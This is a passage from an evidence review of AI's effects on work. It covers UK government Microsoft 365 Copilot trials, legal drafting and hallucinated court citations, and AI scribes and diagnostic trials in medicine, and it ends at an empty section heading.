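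AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated participants by 0.83. If scores follow a bell curve, the average less educated participant with AI did better than about 89% of less educated participants without it. AI cut the more educated group's lead by about three quarters, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14.

The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem and recall some details. People who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and the less educated did slightly better. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that people stop thinking when AI does the work. But these questions came right after a task of about 20 minutes, so they don't measure how a year of relying on AI affects someone's skills.

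AI does not always help weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in which small business owners in Kenya received AI advice. The advice had no significant effect on revenue or profit on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well gained, while those whose businesses had been struggling lost. One plausible explanation is that when the task is to reply to a boss, the AI's text provides most of what is needed, whereas the value of business advice depends on how well the owner judges which parts to follow.

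### The UK government's Copilot trials

Most office workers do more than one kind of task in a day. They get a general assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams and is a different product from GitHub Copilot. The UK government has published several evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The largest trial, described in the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covered 20,000 government employees in the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of them would not want to go back to working without Copilot. The average comes from a survey in which 7,115 users estimated their own savings, with no comparison group. As in many surveys of programmers, users could not report a slowdown, because the lowest available answer was "none or less than 5 minutes".

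The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and looked more closely at its own 1,000 licences. For a week, licence holders kept a diary of each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long it would have taken without it. The evaluators subtracted time when people threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. They were strict about these extra tasks, treating them as worth nothing.

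The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports small time savings on most uses, with the largest on writing. Generating images and scheduling meetings took longer with Copilot, but people in the cross-government survey thought it saved them 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling. The department's diaries contain only 14 examples of scheduling, too few to settle the matter, but the difference illustrates how much the answer can depend on the method.

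The diaries also cast some doubt on the figure of 26 minutes a day. About 32% of the licence holders returned one, and together they recorded 1,424 uses, or roughly four or five per person in the week. At that rate, each use would have to save almost half an hour to add up to that much. Other departments may have used Copilot more, and people surely forgot to write down some uses, but they would have had to forget a great many to explain the whole difference.

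The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, but its trial of Copilot would almost certainly have missed an increase in output of a few percent. The evaluators did not count finished work, and their evidence from colleagues came from a handful of people without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement. Some accounts of the trial therefore go too far in concluding that Copilot doesn't work.

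Two other departments used better comparisons. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for their jobs, backgrounds and attitudes to AI. HM Revenue & Customs, the tax authority, distributed 3,000 licences at random. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports a saving of 2–3% of the working week, or about an hour, after the department corrected for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey.

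| Trial | Basis of the estimate | Time saved per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | Users' estimates, no comparison group | 26 minutes |
| Work and Pensions | Users compared with non-users, adjusted for differences | 19 minutes |
| Revenue & Customs | Random licences, users' estimates adjusted for bias | about 12 minutes |

The estimates fall as the methods get stricter, though differences in the departments' work may also contribute. All three figures rely on self-reports, and programmers have misjudged their own speed, which is a reason for caution about even the lowest figure. But for a typical civil servant, 12 minutes a day seems more believable than 26.

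Governments have nevertheless made large purchases on the basis of numbers like these. HM Revenue & Customs planned to have 50,000 Copilot licences by 2026, after a pilot that projected a saving of two million hours a year (Horton, 2025, *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*). That is 40 hours a year per person, or a little less than an hour a week. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff after a trial that reported savings of 43 minutes a day, more than three times the tax authority's figure (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

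### Private firms and the Danish pay records

Savings also seem small outside government. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 employees in the UK in 2026, and most of those who used AI at work reported saving little time. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports that only 10% of the staff surveyed in finance, banking and insurance saved more than five hours a week, about a quarter saved more than two hours, and over a third used AI but saved no time. The average participant in the cross-government trial saved just over two hours a week, more than most of the finance, banking and insurance staff.

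The Deloitte survey gives one reason for the low figures. The most common uses were searching for information, summarising it and polishing emails, which are a small part of most jobs. Artificial Lawyer argues that firms have added a little AI to existing routines and would gain much more by redesigning the work around it. That may be right, but a survey of time saved under existing routines can't show how much redesigned ones would save.

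*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports an experiment that randomly gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to about half of 7,137 workers at 66 firms. The researchers used software records rather than self-reports to measure how people spent their time. Workers who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week, but there was no detectable change in the amount or mix of work that people did. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and would benefit from evidence of a larger effect.

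This is the best evidence that a general assistant saves office workers time, because it comes from a large randomised trial and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it only covers email, and the software could record when somebody stopped writing messages but not whether they used the two hours to improve other work or to take a longer break.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including office clerks, accountants and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Their earnings and hours did not change noticeably compared with those of similar workers, and the researchers ruled out average effects larger than about 2%.

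Pay is an indirect measure of output, so this result does not prove that chatbots achieve nothing at work, as people sometimes claim. An employee who gets 3% more done will rarely receive a 3% rise, especially within a year or two. The Danish data are strong evidence that early chatbots did not transform these jobs, but they are compatible with small gains that benefited employers or customers, or made the work easier for employees.

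### Where the minutes go

Thousands of people can each save time without anyone noticing more work getting done, partly because the savings come in pieces too small to use. Nearly half of the uses recorded in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries were summarising a meeting, writing an email, summarising messages or asking a simple question. If Copilot saves someone three minutes on each of four emails spread over a day, they save 12 minutes in total, but they don't get those minutes in one block that they could use to start something else.

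Small time savings are also hard to combine across people. If 37 people each work 7.4 hours a day and each save 12 minutes, the team saves one person's full working day. But unless somebody redistributes the tasks, the team still needs all 37 people, who will just be slightly less hurried. Redistributing the tasks may be difficult, because the person who leaves may be the only one who understands the pension rules.

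Many office routines also involve other people. Anyone can answer emails faster on their own, but an hour-long weekly meeting gets shorter only if the whole group agrees. This would explain why, in the trial by Dillon and colleagues, Copilot cut the time people spent on email but didn't change the rest of their work. Firms gave it to individuals, who could change only what they controlled.

AI can also move work from the writer to the reader. If a sender saves ten minutes by having Copilot turn three bullet points into a page of prose, but eight recipients each lose two minutes reading it, the office loses six minutes overall. A survey of the sender would still record a saving. None of the government trials measured this, so it is unclear how often it happens.

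Time saved with Copilot may be useful even if it doesn't show up in the statistics. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions said they spent it on project delivery, planning and support for senior leaders. They also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than comparable non-users did, though the people who volunteered for Copilot may have been happier to begin with. At the Department for Business and Trade, neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other staff. An employer might reasonably pay for these benefits even if output stayed the same, as long as it didn't also count them as two million extra hours of work.

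### How the evidence compares with coding

The evidence on customer support is as good as the evidence on coding, and in one respect better. The support study counted problems solved for real customers, while the Microsoft study counted merged pull requests, which users may never notice. The coding evidence is broader, with results from many companies and from agents released as recently as 2026.

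The writing and consulting trials are about as reliable as the laboratory trials of programming, and they too may overstate the gains in everyday work. The gains in programming shrank in realistic settings, and those in office work probably do too, since the time saved was 40% on a press release but only 12 minutes a day at the tax authority. But those figures come from different people, tools and tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the setting.

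General office work has no good equivalent of METR's randomized trial with experienced programmers, and no good measurements of undetected errors. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot noticed hallucinations in Copilot's output and checked it inconsistently, but nobody knows how many mistakes ended up in letters or briefings.

Agents are another large gap in the evidence, because all the trials above tested chatbots or assistants. An agent that processes a whole batch of expense claims could free hours at a time instead of scattered minutes, but it could also repeat the same mistake across the entire batch. The small savings from Copilot in 2024 are weak evidence about either possibility.

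Some administrative work would be easy to study well, because departments already count it. The Department for Work and Pensions tested Copilot with staff in its central offices but not with those in Jobcentres, who deal directly with the public. Central staff write plans and briefings, whose value is difficult to measure. A trial with staff who handle benefit claims could count the claims they decide each week, how long claimants wait, and how many decisions are overturned on appeal.

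## Law: faster drafting and unreliable citations

Lawyers read files, write documents and answer questions like other office workers, but more people check their writing for mistakes. An opponent searches a court filing for errors, and a judge can punish the lawyer who made them. Law is therefore one of the few fields with a public record of AI mistakes that the person responsible for checking missed.

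Legal tasks differ in how a lawyer can check a model's work, and in what the check is likely to miss:

| Task | How a lawyer checks the result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing documents and extracting terms | Look up the quoted passage in the file | A passage the model overlooked |
| Drafting | Read the draft against the client's facts and instructions | A clause that causes trouble years later |
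| Research | Confirm that each cited case exists, then read it | A case for the other side that the model left out |
| Advice | Weigh it against the law and the client's aims | A bad prediction, which may take years to come to light |

### Finding facts in a file

AI output is quickest to check in document review, and a recent trial found that AI made this work faster and more accurate. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles. Only 6% of defendants there respond. When a defendant doesn't, the court can rule for the creditor by default if the paperwork meets more than a dozen requirements. A case averages about 55 pages, and the court's attorneys have roughly four minutes to review it. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have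 refused judgment in 4% of them and awarded less money in another 10%, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

The team built an assistant that looks for evidence on each requirement and quotes the relevant passage or table, so the reviewer can check it against the original. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search through many pages. The students without AI had more time and resources than court staff do, which probably made the assistant's measured advantage smaller. However, the participants were students rather than court attorneys, and the assistant's designers also ran the trial.

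The court could settle the question by running its own experiment. If the assistant cut the share of judgments that the court should have refused from 4% to 2%, about 1,100 cases in each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The court reviews up to 30,000 such requests a year, so it would receive enough cases in about a month.

Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. AI highlighting of important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is some evidence that the effort of checking matters, since highlighting leaves readers with the original text, while a careful reader has to check a summary against it.

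Evidence from practising lawyers is more limited. Tan and colleagues gave four software lawyers a model trained to check dataset licences and found large time savings, but did not measure how accuracy changed.

### Drafting with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI in legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited students at the University of Minnesota Law School, 59 of whom finished. After a few hours of training, each student did four typical junior lawyer's tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. The students timed themselves, and the researchers graded the work without knowing which tasks had been done with GPT-4.

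| Task | Time saved with GPT-4 | Grade without GPT-4 (out of 4) | Grade with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a federal court | 24.1% | 3.14 | 3.31 |
| Contract with a house painter | 32.1% | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Section of an employee handbook | 21.1% | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| Memo advising a client | 11.8% | 2.92 | 2.85 |

Only the improvement in the contract was statistically significant, at about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. Weaker students improved the most on the tasks where GPT-4 helped, but students of all levels saved similar amounts of time. The students also correctly guessed which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most, whereas the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI had affected their work.

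GPT-4 saved the least time on the memo, which required students to read four cases and advise a company whether to put an allergy warning on its product. That fits the idea that AI helps less as work moves from drafting towards advice, though one memo is weak evidence.

Choi and colleagues call their results almost certainly a lower bound on how much AI can speed up legal work, because lawyers now have better models, specialised tools and more practice. They are probably right about first drafts. But the researchers told students to stop once they would feel comfortable handing the work to a supervising lawyer, so the recorded time leaves out the supervisor's check. Three of the four tasks also required no legal research, so the students had few chances to rely on a case GPT-4 had invented.

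### A reasoning model and a research tool

A second trial tested newer technology on work that offered more opportunities for such mistakes. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students do six tasks with no AI, with o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before answering. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that finds relevant documents before writing. The 2025 working paper reported 127 participants from two law schools, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

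Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks and productivity on five, with statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130%. If quality had stayed the same, gains of that size would cut the time needed by 33% to 57%. The students did especially well with AI on complex work such as writing persuasive letters and analysing complaints. Two law firms and the two universities paid for the study, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

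The researchers counted invented material separately. vLex's *Ready for Primetime*, an announcement from the company behind Vincent, quotes the working paper's totals of 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent, 4 in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to show that retrieval makes AI safer than working by hand, though people sometimes cite the figures as proof of this. Even the gap between 3 and 11 could just about be due to chance. If the students' work was split evenly, each total comes from around 250 assignments, so serious invention was uncommon in all three groups.

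AI can also make good work worse. In a newer student trial, stronger writers sometimes did worse after using AI to revise, as Schwarcz discussed on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. Tired or hurried people may accept a smoother but less precise sentence, which matters in law because the difference between "may" and "must" can change what a contract requires.

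### How a model invents a case

An American case citation lists, in a fixed order, the names of the two sides, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, and usually the court and year. A language model's training data contains many citations, and those of famous cases are repeated so often that the model can reproduce them correctly.

For an obscure point of law, the model may have no particular case to reproduce, but it has learned how citations are usually written. It produces a likely surname, then "v.", then a likely company, then a volume number in the right range. Each piece is plausible given the ones before it, but no step checks whether the case exists, so the result can be a correctly formatted citation to a decision that no court ever made. Asking for a case that supports an argument probably increases the risk, because in ordinary legal writing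 a claim that such a case exists is nearly always followed by a citation and rarely by an admission that there is none.

*Retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) reduces the problem by searching a database of real documents, giving the model the most relevant passages, and telling it to answer from them. The software can also check every citation in the answer against the database and flag any without a match, which should catch most made-up cases.

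Retrieval helps much less with describing a real case accurately. The search may miss the leading decision or return one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may present one side's argument as the judge's ruling, or fill a gap with material from its training data. In 2023, LexisNexis advertised its research assistant as having "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A working link proves that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has tracked such marketing and thinks most of the main vendors promised too much and later backed down, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

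### Tests of legal research tools

The best-known test of commercial tools supports that criticism. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But the research dates from 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the companies have since replaced the versions the researchers appear to have tested. The figures are good evidence that retrieval had not solved the problem in 2024, but they are weak evidence of today's error rate.

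Errors still occur. In April 2026 a US appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, the AI tool sold with the Westlaw database. LLRX infers that the lawyer used it after August 2025. One brief can't establish an error rate, but it shows that even an expensive specialist product needs checking.

*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial at New Jersey's public defender office. Experienced defenders asked NotebookLM, a general retrieval tool, 100 questions and gave it a small set of relevant briefs to draw on. They found problems in 66% of the answers, which illustrates how an answer can rest on real documents and still be no use to a lawyer. The figure includes incomplete answers and answers that missed the finer points of a legal situation as well as hallucinations, so it is not comparable with the 17% to 33%. It also depends on which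 briefs the office supplied.

The latest models still fail most long legal assignments when judged by a strict standard. In October 2026 the testing company Vals AI tested models on such work, using a benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. The leading model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026). A draft that fell short on one point could fail by this standard and still be useful.

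It is also unclear how well lawyers would do on the same benchmark. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which presents an agent for legal work, notes that there is no controlled comparison with human lawyers on Harvey's 1,251 assignments. It estimates that the agent takes about ten minutes to do work that would take a lawyer 12.6 hours, making it around 70 times faster. But nobody timed the agent or the lawyers, and the estimate leaves out the review that the paper says a lawyer must do. If that review took three hours, the work would be done only about four times faster.

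### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. In April 2025 Charlotin began collecting similar court decisions from around the world in a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It generally includes a case only if a judge found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

The total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the number of new cases has been falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline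 mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem, given how few cases there are.

The decline is probably real, though it may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390. With the 690 cases known in mid-December 2025, that leaves about 250 unaccounted for. Charlotin presumably found many of those months after the court's decision, so more cases from recent quarters are likely to turn up. The count also misses every mistake that no judge noticed. An opponent can easily spot a made-up case because it can't be found, but a false description of a real case may go unnoticed until somebody reads the decision. If better tools lead to fewer made-up cases but more false descriptions, the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

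The database also can't show how often AI-assisted filings go wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Its 2,334 cases are few compared with the 15 million civil cases that American state courts alone receive each year. Most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). They often have no access to a professional legal database and no training in how to read a judgment.

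### A corrected brief that was still wrong

Experienced lawyers make these mistakes too. In January 2026 the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate disputes. Five days later the other side reported that the brief contained fabricated citations and quotations. The judge's order in the case, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), describes what happened next.

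The day after the complaint, the partner who had signed the brief admitted revising it with an AI tool and not verifying the citations. The partner attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people entrusted with running a business almost always have a financial stake in its success. That decision is about someone using company money for personal benefit and does not state the principle.

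*Perconti* is a real case, so a search for it would not have revealed the mistake. The partner even told the court that the authorities were real and supported the argument. Someone had to open the decision to find the mistake, and apparently nobody at the firm did, even after the warning.

Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. In November the judge ordered the partner to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm because of these precautions. The client won the underlying dispute.

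One case can't show how often trained lawyers skip the check. But it suggests that knowing about hallucinations is not enough to make lawyers check a draft that reads well when a deadline is close.

### Why saved hours may not become money

A law firm that charges by the hour can lose money by working faster. If a contract takes three hours at $349 an hour, the average rate that *Parthenon Law* cites from the software company Clio, the client pays $1,047. If AI cuts the time by 32%, as in the trial by Choi and colleagues, the bill falls by about $335. The client gets all of that saving, and the firm also has to pay for the AI. The firm avoids the loss only if its lawyers fill the freed hour with other paid work or it raises its rates.

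With a fixed fee, the firm would keep the $1,047 and gain an hour. In-house lawyers don't bill clients, so their employer benefits from any time they save. The State Bar of Wisconsin has published an argument that hourly clients will force a change anyway, because they will refuse to pay for research done without AI, just as they would refuse to pay for clothes sewn by hand. That seems plausible for routine work, but a client who could lose a $50 million case may be happy to pay for the slower method if it seems safer.

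The need to check AI's work limits what a firm gains from it, however the firm bills. California's state bar tells lawyers that they must review, validate and correct what AI produces. The Delaware judge called the duty to check "nondelegable" and wrote that a lawyer can't meet it by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI program. The person who signs the filing is often the most expensive person on the case. If AI saves a junior lawyer two hours at $250 an hour, but a partner at $600 an hour has to spend an extra hour reading the cited decisions, the firm is $100 worse off.

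Liability also reduces the return. The firm fined $2,500 in Delaware also had to write letters and sworn statements about its mistake over several months, and its name appeared in the legal press. The fine alone, equal to only about seven hours of work at $349 an hour, could tempt a firm to treat fines as a business expense. A lawyer whose error loses a case could face a much larger claim from the client. Separately, *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* warns that if a lawyer gives confidential details to a commercial AI tool, the client could lose the right to keep them from the other side.

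So far the legal market shows little sign of reorganising around AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* reports that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers in the United States worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, almost the same as the 28.7% in 2019. One might expect that share to rise if AI let companies bring more work in-house by making it cheaper for their own lawyers to do. Billable hours have fallen in specialties such as patents and tax, but the decline began before generative AI became widely available. The employment figures end too early to show any effect of the agents of 2026.

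Because law firms often bill by the hour, a trial in them would have to measure more than hours or revenue. It could randomly assign new cases to teams with and without AI and record everyone's time, including the partner's, for several months. Independent lawyers who don't know which teams had AI would then look up every decision cited in a sample of the work and check for important cases the teams had missed. The trial would also need to record what the client paid and what each side spent on fixing mistakes. If 1% of documents normally contained a serious error, detecting a rise to 2% would require about 2,300 documents in each group. J.J. Prescott, who worked on the second student trial, told Law Quadrangle (2025) that he hoped firms would evaluate AI in real use.

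### The case for optimism

By July 2025, nearly all major law firms had begun to explore AI for drafting and litigation, and many had embraced it, according to *Robo-Counsel* (Davis and Marco, 2025), an article from the large firm Skadden. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, the students who work at firms during the holidays, said they had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. According to the State Bar of Wisconsin's article, firms that use AI well are likely to gain an advantage in high-volume work such as contracts and regulation.

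Widespread use is decent evidence that lawyers find the tools helpful for something, but weaker evidence that the tools are profitable, since a firm might buy AI because clients ask about it or rivals have it. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* finds that firms with lower revenue per lawyer report using AI more thoroughly. That could mean cheaper firms are using it to compete with expensive ones, in which case much of the gain will go to clients as lower prices.

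Schwarcz makes a better argument for optimism in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*. The useful comparison is between lawyers who have AI and similar lawyers who don't, though critics tend to ask whether AI can do legal work alone. People also make mistakes without AI. The students in the second trial produced four hallucinations when working without it, and the court in Los Angeles granted judgments it should have refused long before it was offered an AI assistant.

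About three quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer. For someone in that position facing eviction, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be better than nothing. But people without lawyers are poorly equipped to notice its mistakes, and they already account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database. The Los Angeles assistant avoids this problem because the court's own attorneys check its output. It could spare a defendant a wrongful debt even if the defendant never uses AI or replies to the lawsuit.

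## Medicine: paperwork, diagnosis and advice to patients

Researchers have now run a fair number of randomised trials of language models in medicine. Most measured how long doctors spent on notes or how well they did on written cases, and very few measured whether patients got better. The evidence differs a lot between writing up consultations, helping doctors make decisions, and advising patients directly.

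### Notes drafted by an AI that listens

An *AI scribe* drafts the record of a consultation. A phone or computer records the conversation, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then extracts the medically relevant parts and arranges them into a note covering the symptoms, findings and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

Checking a note takes fairly little effort because the doctor was in the room and can often compare it with a fresh memory, whereas a lawyer has to look up a cited case. The doctor's memory may be less fresh after twenty patients, though, and a false statement is easier to spot than an omission.

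In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe for two months from November 2024. The records software logged how long each doctor spent on notes. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time than doctors without a scribe (interval: 1.8% to 17.2% less). DAX users spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two intervals overlap a lot, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is the better product.

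The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, but these figures are averages over all visits. If the whole saving came from the visits with Nabla, then Nabla cut the time spent on those notes by roughly a third. But doctors presumably used it where they expected it to help, so using it for every patient might not triple the saving.

Non-randomised studies also report small time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes research on more than 1,800 clinicians. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises another study that found a modest reduction. The longer notes in that study take more time to read, as do emails that Copilot makes longer.

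Doctors seem to overestimate the time they save, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), a pilot in one medical group, most doctors said the AI scribe saved them hours a week. The logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the doctors were estimating their time on records outside clinic hours. But the logs covered only the heaviest users, who should have saved the most.

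Clinicians rarely use the time saved to see more patients. Mass General Brigham reports an increase of 0.5 visits per clinician per week, which is less than 1% for someone who sees 70 patients a week. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (2026), which used simulated appointments, a scribe cut the share of the visit spent on paperwork from 36.3% to 11.2% but did not significantly shorten the visit. If clinicians spend the spare minutes talking with the patient, that may be a good use of the time, but it doesn't increase output.

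### Less exhaustion, for reasons that are unclear

The stronger case for scribes is that doctors who use them find work less draining. At UCLA, users of both products reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion than doctors without a scribe, though the drop in exhaustion was statistically clear only for DAX. The University of Wisconsin ran a second randomised trial, in which 66 practitioners started using a scribe at different times over 24 weeks. They used it for 38% of 71,487 notes, according to Consultant360. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that burnout and time on notes both fell.

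Studies with weaker designs report larger effects. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) found that the share of clinicians with burnout dropped from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. It compared 263 clinicians in six health systems with themselves a month earlier, so a quieter month or the novelty of the tool could explain part of the drop. The pilot in a single medical group found no significant change in burnout.

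*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of scribes, only two of them randomised. It rated the evidence on time saved as low-certainty, and its average was compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate loss. The range of effects on burnout that it predicted for a new study included no effect.

Doctors feel much better when they use AI scribes, even though the scribes save them little time. A researcher on the study of 1,800 clinicians thinks the time saved is unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. Doctors may also be relieved to look at the patient instead of the keyboard, or to leave the clinic without a pile of unwritten notes. Enthusiasm for the tool may also have affected the results, because doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe and rated their own exhaustion.

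### Mistakes in the record

An AI scribe has to interpret a conversation as well as transcribe it. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) gives an example from a test consultation about a sore wrist. The clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The AI recorded in its note that the clinician had fitted the splint.

The example comes from *One note in three*, a study in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, many of them staged, through three commercial scribes. By their definition, one note in three contained an error. Doctors who write their own notes from memory also make mistakes and leave things out, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors the scribes add. The notes were also drafts, and a doctor would correct some of the errors before signing.

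Doctors in the UCLA trial said clinically significant inaccuracies turned up "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, which is reassuring about immediate harm. But a wrong dose or a missing allergy in a record may not hurt anyone until another doctor relies on that record a year later, and a two-month trial would probably miss such delayed harm.

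Lijo's break-even calculation suggests that a few such errors could cancel the time saved. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day and saves 13.6 minutes in total would save 68 minutes over five days. If the scribe adds one undetected error per hundred notes, that is one error in the same five days, so the scribe saves time overall only if the average error takes less than 68 minutes to put right. Most errors probably take up no time, because nobody ever uses the sentence in question, but a few could take far more than an hour and could injure a patient.

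### GPT-4 and the doctors who barely improved

The best-known trial of diagnosis found that a model did well alone but hardly helped doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The cases described real patients from an older study and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

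For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and up to three next steps. Graders marked these answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the interval for the difference ran from 4 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, it scored 92%.

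These percentages are shares of the available marks, not of patients correctly diagnosed. A doctor who named the right disease but wrote little about the evidence would lose marks, while language models tend to write thorough answers. The researchers had also refined their GPT-4 instructions by trial and error, whereas 29 of the 50 doctors used language models less than once a month, if at all. Thoroughness and practice in writing instructions may therefore explain part of the gap between 76% and 92%.

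Goh and colleagues also suggest that doctors may have stuck with their first impression, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. It adds that the result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

A trial with medical students had a better result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that a model improved students' diagnosis of diseases of the joints and immune system. People with less experience may gain more, as in customer support, or may be more willing to take advice.

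### Decisions about treatment

Qualified doctors also did better with GPT-4 when deciding what to do for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 92 doctors on five cases that experts had written for a medical podcast. Such decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in the lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may be better for someone who does not have long to live.

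Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so this time doctors with the model did about as well as the model alone. Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes (about 17%) longer on each case than those without it.

The scoring may have exaggerated the gain because graders awarded points for good ideas but deducted none for bad ones. If GPT-4 suggested six steps, two of them dangerous, a doctor who copied all six would have scored as well as one who left out the dangerous two. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that the contrast between the two trials could come from the tasks, the information provided, the scoring or how doctors used the model.

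Neither trial measured health outcomes. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A better model might help more, though doctors who ignore good suggestions from GPT-4 might also ignore them from a newer model.

### Newer systems on harder cases

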